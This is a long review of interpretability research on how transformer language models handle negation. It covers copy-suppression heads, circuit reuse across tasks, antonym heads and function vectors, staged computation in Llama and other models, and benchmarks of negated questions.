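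The same head can still do different jobs in the two tasks. Heads 7.3 and 8.10 change where the name movers look in the task with names, but affect the final scores directly in the task with truth values. Saraipour and Zhang also equate the original S-inhibition heads with the heads that raise the score of the distractor's truth word, but their example, head 8.8, isn't on Wang and colleagues' list of S-inhibition heads. Head 8.10 is on the list, and it lowers that word's score. The best evidence for reuse is therefore that heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the same thing in both tasks.

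### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, to find its main role across ordinary text. They call that role copy suppression and illustrate it with the opening "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict that the next word will be one that is already in the text, in this case "love".
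2. Head 10.7 uses this prediction as its query. The prediction matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of "love", which helps "war".

The same thing happens after "Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the head lowers a third "Adobe" and helps "passwords".

The head's weights support steps 2 and 3. For 95.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a query that represents the token as a prediction matches that token's own key better than any other key. For 84.7%, the token is among the ten whose scores the head lowers most when it attends to that token. These figures cover nearly all of GPT-2's vocabulary, not just names and truth values.

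McDougall and colleagues then stripped the head down to see how much of its effect copy suppression accounts for. They let it use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers those tokens. They measured how far the resulting predictions moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

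share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(direct contribution removed) = 76.9%.

The share rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most.

The remaining 23% could include other functions, and an average over web text is weak evidence about prompts as rare as those about opposite statements. McDougall and colleagues' results on repeated sequences of random tokens are more informative. No other head in GPT-2 small was better than head 10.7 at suppressing the token that would continue the repetition, and none was better at suppressing names. Random tokens have no truth values, so negation can't explain this behaviour. A dedicated component would have few other uses, so head 10.7 doesn't qualify.

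### One operation with opposite results

Copy suppression explains why head 10.7 hurts performance on simple prompts, where "true" is the right answer, and helps on opposite prompts, where "true" is the wrong answer. In both cases, other heads raise the score of "true" by copying it, and head 10.7 responds to that prediction by lowering the score. The head doesn't need to respond to "matches" or "opposites".

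Saraipour and Zhang found no significant influence of earlier heads on the queries of the suppressing heads, which doesn't fit this account well. In copy suppression, the head's query depends on what earlier parts of the model predict, and McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers control the negative heads' attention in the names task. Redundancy might explain the discrepancy. If several heads raise "true", patching any one of them would barely change the prediction that head 10.7 receives. Patching all the copying heads at once would test this.

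Copy suppression also doesn't explain the whole flip. Because the head responds to the prediction of "true", its effect should weaken as that prediction weakens. In the names task, the negative heads make "Mary" less likely, but not enough to change the model's top answer. Suppression can change the answer only if another candidate is almost as likely, so something else must make "false" almost as likely as "true". McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head suppresses in different contexts, which is what most needs explaining for negation.

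Reusing copy suppression can help flip a truth value that the text states, but it can't exclude a word that isn't in the text. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the head has no earlier "Madrid" to attend to and can't keep that remembered fact out of the answer. Likewise, in the sentences about abilities, "jump" is a possible continuation of "cannot" but doesn't appear before it. This may be one reason why Al Mofael and colleagues traced the effect of negative words to layers 4 to 6 and not to the late negative heads.

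### How much of a circuit serves another task?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested reuse on a larger scale. They reproduced the names circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task called Colored Objects, in which each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads that mattered most for each task. The two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 (78%) belonged to both.

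The shared heads include most of those that detect repeated words and copy the answer. The two tasks differ mainly in how the model directs the copying. In the task with names, three inhibition heads reduce attention to the wrong name, and a negative head, 19.1, lowers its score. In the task with colours, three other heads supply information about which object the question is about.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the inhibition heads could correct its errors if they attended to the right places. They forced these heads and head 19.1 to split their attention between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when they changed only head 19.1 and to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads. The copying heads also attended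 less to the wrong colours, as expected from how the names circuit works.

However, the researchers themselves specified which colours were wrong, which was the most important information. In the unmodified model, head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token, which often means that a head is inactive, and the inhibition heads make performance slightly worse. The experiment shows that these heads can suppress wrong answers in a new task, but not that the model can direct them. Negation poses the same problem, since a model may well have a general way to lower a word's score but must still identify which word's score to lower when the prompt contains "not" or "opposites".

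Models don't always reuse components across tasks, either. Merullo and colleagues note that the names circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the circuit for completing a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. Li and Subramani's more recent results, discussed earlier, are more consistent with reuse of heads and MLPs than with reuse of neurons.

### Heads that supply the opposite word

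A head could also turn "true" into "false" in one step, by attending to "true" and writing "false". Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, look for heads of this kind without running the model. For each head they compute

*M* = *E* × *W* × *U*,

where *E* turns words into vectors, *W* is the head's OV matrix, and *U* turns vectors into scores for words. Each row of *M* stands for a word that the head might attend to, and shows how strongly the head would then promote every possible output. To find heads that supply antonyms, Elhelo and Geva take a list of pairs such as "hot" and "cold" and count how often the second word is near the top of the first word's row. A head counts as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs. To find heads that suppress a word's antonym, they reverse the sign of the scores.

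In Llama-3.1 8B, the antonym scores correlated with the heads' outputs when the model ran, at 0.90 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.86 when it could use the context. The weights can therefore help identify which heads supply opposites. But a head can pass the 15% threshold while missing most pairs.

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations, including capitals and translations, and found that heads often implement several of them. They sorted the relations into four categories. The share of classified heads that implemented relations from more than one category generally fell with model size, from 38% in GPT-2 XL to 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Results from small GPT-2 models may therefore overstate how much larger models reuse individual heads.

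Only some relations depend on heads that look dedicated. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads for naming capitals from Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "fast" and "faster", lowered accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. Their results for this model don't include antonyms, so they don't show which pattern antonym heads follow.

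Head 10.7 isn't an antonym head in this sense, because the words it promotes after attending to "true" are unrelated ones such as "depot", and "false" does not appear among them.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a more general part of the process in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models lists of example pairs, such as words and their opposites, to find which attention heads carry information about the task. For each head, they took its average output on prompts with correct pairs, inserted it into prompts with shuffled pairs, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across many tasks. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of those heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

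Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2% on prompts of the form "The word 'x', means", with no examples given. The test used only words whose antonyms GPT-J could already produce when given ten examples, so the vector triggered an existing ability.

The same ten heads carry the vectors for capitals, plurals and French translations, so they aren't dedicated to opposites. They also seem to carry the instruction rather than the answer. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that later layers must still compute the answer. Todd and colleagues point out that no fixed vector could produce antonyms by addition alone. Suppose that adding *v* turns "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding it twice must then lead back to the starting word, so 2*v* = 0 and *v* = 0. A constant push towards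 "false" has the same limitation, since it can turn "true" into "false" but not the reverse, which resembles the asymmetry in GPT-2 small. A head's OV matrix doesn't have this limitation because it multiplies the vector. It could keep the component that "hot" and "cold" share and reverse the sign of the component that distinguishes them.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads behind function vectors with the heads whose representation of a concept stays most similar across formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two groups are in similar layers, but the top 20 heads of each barely overlap. Inserting states from one format into another identified the same causal heads as before, which supports reuse across formats. But the heads that make a model give an opposite may not be the ones that represent oppositeness consistently across formats, so a search for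 one group could easily miss the other.

### "Not hot" does not mean "cold"

Soup that isn't hot may be cold, but it may also be lukewarm. Logicians call "hot" and "cold" contraries because the same soup can't be both but can be neither. A statement and its negation are contradictories, which means exactly one of them is true. An attention head that maps "hot" to "cold" therefore produces something stronger than "not hot". It also can't handle "not Madrid", because Madrid has no opposite.

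Negating "true" or "false" gives the same result as taking its antonym, since an ordinary statement that isn't true is false. Saraipour and Zhang's opposite prompts therefore can't show whether a model is performing logical negation or supplying an antonym. The prompts also contain the word "opposites", which comes close to asking for an antonym directly.

A longer prompt could separate the two:

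> Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement B and statement C are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement C is

The right answer is "true", because the two reversals cancel out. A head that attends to "true" and writes "false" would favour the wrong answer, and so would copy suppression. Plain copying would get this prompt right but the original one wrong, so a model that reliably solved both would need more than any of these operations.

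Saraipour and Zhang tested whether their circuit for opposites works with other words by replacing "true" and "false" with four other pairs, without changing the circuit's parts. The circuit's average logit difference was 102% of the full model's for "correct" and "incorrect", 93% for "right" and "wrong", and 81% for "good" and "bad". As the reuse view predicts, most of the mechanism doesn't depend on particular truth words. But the figure was only 34% for "positive" and "negative", even though the full model did better on this pair than on any other, so parts outside the circuit must contribute a lot there. All of these pairs are also antonyms, so the test doesn't show whether the circuit negates or supplies opposites.

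### The reply: the answer is not in the prompt

Saraipour and Zhang reply to the reuse view by pointing out that the word "false" doesn't occur in an opposite prompt that says "Statement A is true", so no head can produce it by copying. They take this as strong evidence that the suppressing heads represent the less supported word of a pair. In their view, earlier researchers missed this because the names they studied, such as Mary and John, aren't negations of each other.

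Suppression can help without producing the answer itself, although the objection about copying is correct. Lowering the score of "true" can be enough to put "false" ahead of it. A general component that raises both truth words after "Statement B is" could then lift "false" above unrelated words.

The reply therefore depends mostly on the MLPs. Ablating them reduces performance on opposite prompts but has little effect on simple ones. If the MLPs respond to the suppression of "true" by raising "false" in particular, they add a step that neither copying nor suppression provides. The comparison with names gives this some support. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single MLP after the first layer and still get good performance on names, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the ability.

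But the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 also help on complex prompts, which contain the right answer but no negation. The suppressing heads help on both complex and opposite prompts, so these MLPs may support suppression in general. A whole MLP is also too large to be a dedicated part in the sense used here, because it processes every position of every text. Any dedicated part would have to be a smaller group of neurons inside it, and Saraipour and Zhang tested only whole MLPs.

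Brief tests of other models don't consistently favour either view. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-1.7B, the MLPs again mattered on opposite prompts, but the suppressing heads were not the ones that contributed most. In Pythia 1.4B, success depended on the suppressing heads, and the MLPs were less important.

The simple prompts are a more direct test. Head 10.7 lowers "true" there too, so if the MLPs automatically raised one truth word whenever the other was suppressed, they should have a visible effect. Saraipour and Zhang found almost none. The copying heads may outweigh the suppression before it can trigger the MLPs. If they don't, the MLPs must also depend on some signal that simple prompts lack, and reused suppression can't be the whole mechanism. The signal need not come from the word "opposites", because the MLPs also matter on complex prompts. It could be anything that marks the most recent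 truth word as the wrong one to repeat.

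## The case that negation is computed in stages across the network

Recalling a fact can be a matter of adding up independent contributions, as Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts*, but negation can't work this way. Suppose that the score of an answer *a* were a plain sum of contributions from the category in the prompt, the denied property and the word "not":

score(*a*) = *f*(*a*, category) + *g*(*a*, property) + *h*(*a*, "not").

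The last term doesn't depend on the property, so "not" would change the gap between "solid" and "gas" by the same amount in every prompt. But the gap has to shift in favour of "solid" after "not a gas" and in favour of "gas" after "not a solid", and no fixed *h* can do both. On the third view, combining "not" with the word it negates is one stage in a computation that runs through much of the network.

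The main evidence comes from a study that Zhou and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. They traced how Llama-3.1-8B computes negation and checked parts of that computation in Mistral-7B.

### Models react to "not" but often answer wrongly

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of factual questions by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the number to 162, and put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is:

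> An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a

> An animal that is not an amphibian is a

Each pair has two possible answers, here "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The word "indeed" keeps the two prompts aligned word for word. It also avoids a weakness of the GPT-2 study by Al Mofael and colleagues, which compared prompts with an extra word to prompts without one, although "indeed" isn't neutral.

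The researchers tested six open-weight base models of about 7 billion parameters, which were trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. A model got a prompt right if it gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one. The models were right on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

A second measure, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity, compares the two prompts of a pair. Let

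Δ = logit("dog") − logit("frog").

Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which Δ is higher on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one. Suppose "frog" leads "dog" by 5 logits after "indeed" and by 1 logit after "not" (invented figures). Δ rises from −5 to −1, so the pair counts as sensitive, even though the model still wrongly prefers "frog" on the negated prompt. Sensitivity was 95–98% across the six models, so "not" nearly always moves the preference in the right direction, but about half the time it doesn't move it far enough to make the answer correct.

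Using "dog" as the only right answer doesn't explain the low accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose by only 4 to 8 percentage points, and sensitivity rose slightly.

They take the high sensitivity as a sign that the models contain a working mechanism for negation, which something else outweighs. They replaced the two answers with random words 500 times, and the random pairs never produced as large an average shift. This rules out noise, but not a simpler explanation. On affirmative prompts, the models almost always favor "frog" over the other answer, so any change that weakens the link between "amphibian" and "frog" will shrink that preference and count as sensitivity, whereas random words start with no such preference to shrink. A fairer comparison would be a prompt like "An animal that eats an amphibian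 is a", which weakens the link without denying anything. If sensitivity were also about 95% there, we could learn little about negation from the measure.

### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside the models, so their account of the mechanism doesn't depend on sensitivity. In one of their examples, about things that are not gases at room temperature, "not" comes before "gas" and the answer has to appear several words later.

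In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "gas". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the denied phrase, for both versions of every prompt, and reduced each vector to the two dimensions along which the vectors varied most. They then trained a probe to find a direction separating the negated versions from the affirmative ones. By layer 4 of 32, the probe classified unseen prompts almost perfectly.

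That finding is modest by itself. The probe shows that the vector at "gas" carries information about the preceding word, and a similar probe might well separate "hot gas" from "cold gas". Zhou and colleagues think the vector at this point could be a plain sum of "gas" and a direction for "not". If so, the model has marked "gas" as negated but hasn't yet computed what the negation implies. Tariq and colleagues found layer-10 features in Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never" and "un-". These features could be a specialised form of this early stage, in which case they would be compatible with a computation in stages.

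Around layer 14, attention carries the result to the last position, where the model forms its answer. Zhou and colleagues showed this in two ways. First, they applied attention sinking, the ablation that lets a head attend only to the first token and the current one, to a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when those layers were centred on layer 14. Second, they used a form of path patching, replacing the attention output in a few layers with the output from the affirmative prompt and counting how many correct answers became wrong. The middle layers again had the largest effect, and both methods gave similar results in Mistral-7B.

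The two experiments compensate for each other's weaknesses. Patching can break an answer by bringing in something new, since the affirmative prompt itself makes "frog" more likely. Sinking brings in nothing from another prompt, so when it breaks an answer, the model must have lost something that the attention was carrying. Sinking is also a fairly mild intervention, since the last position in Llama-3.1-8B already gives 79.5% of its attention, on average, to the two tokens that sinking leaves available. However, both experiments intervene on all the heads in several layers at once, so they can't show whether the computation depends on two heads or on most of them, which is where the first and third views differ.

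Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention output at the last position to see what it carries. For the prompts about gases, the top-ranked words included "solid". For "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean", "inland". If the attention output only lowered the score of "gas", we would not expect "solid" to rank above thousands of unrelated words. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the model builds a representation of "not gas" which favours fitting answers.

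In later layers, MLPs turn this representation into a specific answer. The researchers measured how much each MLP pushes the final vector from the wrong answer towards the right one:

contribution = (output of the MLP, after the final normalisation) · (vector for "dog" − vector for "frog").

Zhou and colleagues compared this contribution between negated and affirmative prompts, and between negated prompts with and without attention sinking. The MLPs that ranked high in both comparisons were roughly those in layers 17 to 25. They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the outputs of these MLPs and see what each was adding. For the prompt about gases, one feature in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic", a plausible next step from "solid". For a list of operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe".

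Nothing suggests that such features are reserved for negation. A feature that promotes "Windows" presumably does so whenever a text calls for Windows. On this account, the last stage of negation consists of ordinary knowledge about operating systems or metals, which the earlier stages have selected.

The evidence for this last stage is also thin. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts by hand, checking roughly 50 features for each. In 8 of the 20, they found features that promoted fitting answers, for a total of 13 interpretable features out of about 1,000. In the other cases, the features made no sense to a human reader, or the analysis attributed the whole effect to the part of the MLP's output that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. The eight successes show how the last stage can work, but they can't establish that it usually works that way.

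A larger gap is that the experiments don't isolate the step that turns "gas" with a tag for "not" into something like "solid". The tag is present at "gas" by layer 4, and something like "solid" reaches the last position around layer 14. MLPs at the position of "gas" might do this between those layers, in which case the attention only moves a finished result. Alternatively, the attention heads might do it during the transfer, and the step could then depend on very few heads. Elhelo and Geva found heads whose weights map a word to its opposite, and a head of that kind could attend to "gas" and write "solid". Applying the logit lens at the position of "gas", layer by layer, and patching the MLPs there would help to separate the two possibilities.

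### Does "solid" really stand for "not gas"?

A few examples don't show how often the attention output favours words that fit the negation. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the ten highest-ranked words from the attention output of each layer from 10 to 18, for every negated prompt, and asked a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to pick out any that were evidence of "not gas", "not in Asia" and so on. It found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. They also had it check the ten lowest-ranked words for any related to what the prompt denied, and it found some in more than 30% of the examples. For "Europe", these included "Europeans", "european" and "europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude from these figures that models both construct and suppress, and that construction plays the larger part.

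One match was enough, and the judge had 90 words per prompt in which to find it (ten from each of nine layers). If each word independently had a probability *q* of passing for reasons that have nothing to do with negation, the chance of at least one match would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^90.

This reaches 80% when *q* is about 1.8%, and 30% when *q* is about 0.4%. The calculation is rough because the words aren't independent, but it shows that the criterion is lenient enough that fewer than two spurious matches per hundred words could produce the headline figure.

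Spurious matches could easily occur, because the category in the prompt favours suitable words even without "not". "An animal that is" should already make "dog" and "horse" more likely, and neither is an amphibian. The judge could count anything incompatible with the denied property, so a model that ignored "not" could still produce evidence of construction. The judge's instructions were to leave out doubtful cases, but their worked example counts "commercial" as evidence for "not biodegradable" on the grounds that it could be related to "unnatural", and "Remaining" on the grounds that it could be related to not decomposing.

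The same problem makes the two percentages hard to compare. Far more words are incompatible with being an amphibian than are related to amphibians, so the search for construction was much more likely to find a match. For the same reason, three forms of "Europe" at the very bottom of a vocabulary of many thousands of words are stronger evidence than "America" near the top. The percentages also measure how often a readable word turned up, not how much construction or suppression contributed to the answer.

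Matches were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage. This is evidence against pure chance, since random matches should be spread evenly over the nine layers. But matches for suppression also peaked at layer 14, which may simply be where attention brings most of the prompt's content, including the category, to the last position.

Running the judge on the affirmative prompts would give a baseline, which Zhou and colleagues do not report. If the attention output for "indeed an amphibian" contained words incompatible with amphibians in, say, 70% of examples, then 80% for "not an amphibian" would be weak evidence for construction. With a baseline of 10%, the evidence would be strong. Yoon and colleagues, who study factual questions, give suppression of the original answer a much larger role.

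### Late attention that favours the denied answer

If a model can get from "not gas" to "solid", something else must explain its poor accuracy on negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to what they call shortcut attention heads, which respond to the negated word and promote words usually associated with it, such as "frog" after "amphibian". These heads act after the transfer around layer 14 and counteract its result.

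To test this, the researchers again used sinking to disable attention at the last position from a chosen layer to the end of the model, trying every starting layer. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, though it should have fallen if the late heads were helping. For comparison, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream partway through the model, which amounts to skipping all the later layers, including their MLPs.

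| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled | First disabled layer | With later layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 53.6% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 61.6% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 59.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 59.4% |

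Disabling only attention worked better than skipping whole layers in every model, and the difference was largest in Llama-3.1. We would expect this if the late MLPs promote the right answer while the late attention promotes the wrong one. But the logit lens, which skips whole layers, can also do badly because it reads a vector that later layers normally process further.

Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts on which they report the gain, which inflates the result. The gains of 17 points for Llama and 21 for Mistral are too large for this to be the main explanation, but the 8 points for the two Qwen models might shrink noticeably on new prompts. Even with the best starting layer, the models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut accounts for only part of the failure. In the remaining cases, the earlier stages may not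 have produced a usable representation of the negation, or it may have been too weak.

The harmful attention also seems to occupy a fairly narrow band of layers, at least in Llama. Disabling only a few layers at a time improved accuracy on negated prompts around layer 17, just after the layers needed for negation, while disabling layers much later in the model hardly changed it. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level by the point where the best ablation started, so disabling the late attention barely reduced it. These prompts are short and have two candidate answers, though. In ordinary text, a recent word often helps predict what follows, and the same heads may be useful for that.

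An accuracy of about 50% might also mean that the models were guessing, with no bias towards the wrong answer. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers have released versions saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't cause such a drop. The early model had apparently learned to associate amphibians with frogs before it learned to override that association when a prompt contained "not", and the final score of 54% reflects a balance between the two. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. These results show when the bias arose but don't link it to particular heads, because the researchers measured only accuracy across the saved versions, not the effect of disabling attention.

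### Negation within the recall of a fact

The phrase "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the thing to avoid. A negated prompt about the capital of Spain is harder because the model has to recall the answer it should avoid. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines the second case in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, using causal interventions on pairs of original and negated factual prompts.

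Researchers usually divide such a fact into a subject (Spain), a relation (capital of) and an object (Madrid). In the workshop study, "not" first becomes part of the information about the relation, and this altered relation then reaches the last position in the middle-to-late layers. After that, the model attends less to the subject and favors the original object less. In the example, it would attend less to "Spain" and so be less likely to produce "Madrid". The study finds no separate switch at the last position that would leave the recall of "Madrid" unchanged and reverse the result at the end.

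This agrees with the route Yoon and colleagues traced through Gemma 3-12B, where the direct path from "not" to the last position had very little effect.

In both Zhou and colleagues' prompts and the factual ones, therefore, "not" first changes the representation of nearby words, and only the changed representation influences the answer. But with "not gas", the attention output seems to contain something that points to solids, whereas reduced attention to "Spain" removes support for Madrid without pointing to any other city.

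Saraipour and Zhang described something close to a late switch in GPT-2 small, but the findings may not conflict. Their prompt contains the word whose probability should fall, whereas "Madrid" never appears in the question about Spain. Their version of path patching also favours late attention heads.

The workshop study uses the route to explain why models handle negation so unreliably. The models have access to "not", but the signal can be lost as it is modified several times inside a pathway that normally recalls the fact. If so, most of the parts involved aren't dedicated to negation, since the model needs the same pathway to answer "Madrid" when the question contains no "not".

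### Swapping the intermediate results

A computation can run in stages and still use specialised parts, as GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between names does. Any ability that involves a word early in the prompt will look staged to some degree, because attention has to carry the information forward. A more demanding test is to predict which intermediate results a staged computation should produce, then check whether changing one of them changes the answer as expected.

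Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, ran a test of this kind. They gave models an assumption and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or remains undetermined. If John did not visit PlaceA, the claim that he visited PlaceA is false, and the claim that he visited PlaceB is undetermined. Their hypothesis is that a model works out two things and combines them. Let *p* be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and let *m* be 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Then

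result = *m* × *p*(assumption) × *p*(claim),

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means undetermined. Two negated sentences about the same event give (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the claim is true, as it should be.

Doan and colleagues tested seven open-weight models. Three were right more than 85% of the time on each behavioural test, while the other four did badly when the events didn't match. The researchers studied two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, in detail. When the prompt contained three assumptions and only one was relevant, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one changed Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one, so the model was not just counting negative words.

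They then looked for the intermediate results inside the models with a method called distributed alignment search. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns which part of an internal vector (here 64 dimensions) to swap between two prompts, so that the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the swapped part carries the polarity of the claim, for instance, replacing "affirmative" with "negated" should turn a true answer into a false one. Because a swap could succeed by copying the other prompt's answer, Doan and colleagues used several controls in which copying would give the wrong result, and they report the lowest success rate among the controls. For Qwen3-8B, the best rates were:

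| Intermediate result | At the end of the claim | Where the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Whether the events match | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The separate polarities can be swapped at the point where the model finishes reading the claim, but hardly at all where it answers. By then the model seems to have kept only the result of comparing them. Phi-4 Mini showed the same pattern with a smaller decline, from 77.0% to 52.4% for the polarity of the claim. This is good evidence that negation is computed in stages, since a single late operation on the word "not" wouldn't produce different results at these two points.

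The almost perfect figures in the last row may only show that the swapped part holds the model's decision, since "the polarities agree" and "the answer is true" are equivalent whenever the events match, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the part doesn't behave like a general record of agreement. When they moved it from a prompt whose events didn't match into one whose events did, the answer reversed almost every time, even when the polarities had the same relation in both prompts and the answer should have stayed the same. In Qwen3-8B, the answer stayed the same in only 11.0% of those cases at the end of the claim and 0.1% where the model answers. The model may compare polarities only when the events match, or it may store the comparison differently when they don't.

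That finding complicates their most direct test of how the intermediate results combine. They started with a prompt whose answer was "undetermined", then inserted a match from one prompt and a polarity relation from another, whose answer was also "undetermined". Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer in 98.5% of cases where the prediction was "true" and 92.3% where it was "false". Inserting only one of the two worked in at most 2.8% of cases, so the two parts evidently interact. But the polarity relation came from a prompt with no match, and it is unclear what that part of the vector means in such a prompt. The experiment therefore can't establish that the model multiplies the two quantities as the formula does.

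Doan and colleagues learned all these swaps from sentences with "did not", but the swap for agreement also worked at least 98.3% of the time with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". On a small set of natural sentences from an existing test collection, the same swap moved the preference between "true" and "false" in the predicted direction in 84–95% of cases across the two models. A dedicated mechanism for negation should work regardless of wording, but so would a part that only held the decision "true" or "false". The earlier representations of polarity are better candidates for a dedicated part, because the controls distinguish them from the final answer. Event matching isn't a candidate, because a model needs it just as much to judge claims without negation.

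## Does negation suppress the original answer or build a new one?

A model can answer "Paris" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" by lowering the score of "Madrid" (suppression), raising the score of "Paris" (construction), or both. Zhou and colleagues found more signs of construction than suppression in prompts that deny a property. Yoon and colleagues found both processes in factual questions, but they give suppression the larger role and attribute failures to suppression that is too weak.

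### How often models repeat their answer

Yoon and colleagues built their test from six existing collections of questions. Two cover facts about the world, two require reasoning about invented people and places, and two ask about images. They negated each question in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and kept 105,048 of the 126,756 resulting pairs. When a model changed a correct answer under negation, they also checked whether the new answer was the right kind, such as a city.

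Among cases answered correctly at first, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answer least often (28.9%) and Gemma 3-27B most often (62.6%), slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Larger Gemma models did better, with the 4B and 12B models changing 39.1% and 47.4% of their answers. When a model changed its answer, the new one was of the right kind in 87–98% of cases. Models that fail therefore usually repeat their original answer and seldom give an irrelevant one.

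Models repeated the original answer after negation more often when they were more confident in it. They also had default answers to negated questions. For example, a model might usually say "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the default.

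That comparison is partly circular because the researchers identified the favourite from the same test outputs, including the repeated answers. If a model repeats "football" in many questions about sports, the repeats can make "football" the favourite, and the cases where the favourite matches the original answer will then contain many repeats. Identifying the favourites from a separate set of questions would remove this problem.

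### Yes/no questions are much easier

Frontier models do far better when they only have to turn "yes" into "no". Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways. One base question states that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks "Is the ground wet?" The negated version asks "Is the ground not wet?" Five models, two of which also ran with high reasoning effort, got both versions right in 92–99% of cases.

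Nested negations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", caused more trouble. GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning got all five versions right for only half of the questions in this category. Its accuracy on individual versions could be much higher, since a model that got each version right 87% of the time, independently, would also get all five right about 50% of the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations to 94%. Across all categories, the share of questions with all five versions right ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 97% for o4-mini.

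The two benchmarks measure different abilities. Gu and Chen told the models to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", so the replacement for a rejected "Yes" was already in the prompt. With the question about Spain, a model has to find a replacement among thousands of cities while avoiding a fact that the question itself prompts it to recall. A model that guesses also has a fair chance of being right in a yes/no format. The negated version of a question didn't always require a new answer either. In one example about a faulty inference, the right answer is "No" for both versions.

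The benchmarks don't share any models, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap. Asking one model both "Is Madrid not the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" would show how much of the gap is due to the question format.

### Is the question itself too odd?

A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain may be treating "not" as a typing error, because people rarely ask such questions. The checks by Yoon and colleagues don't rule this out, because the researchers told their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, not to reject a question merely for being unusual in ordinary conversation. Luna was also one of the eight models under test.

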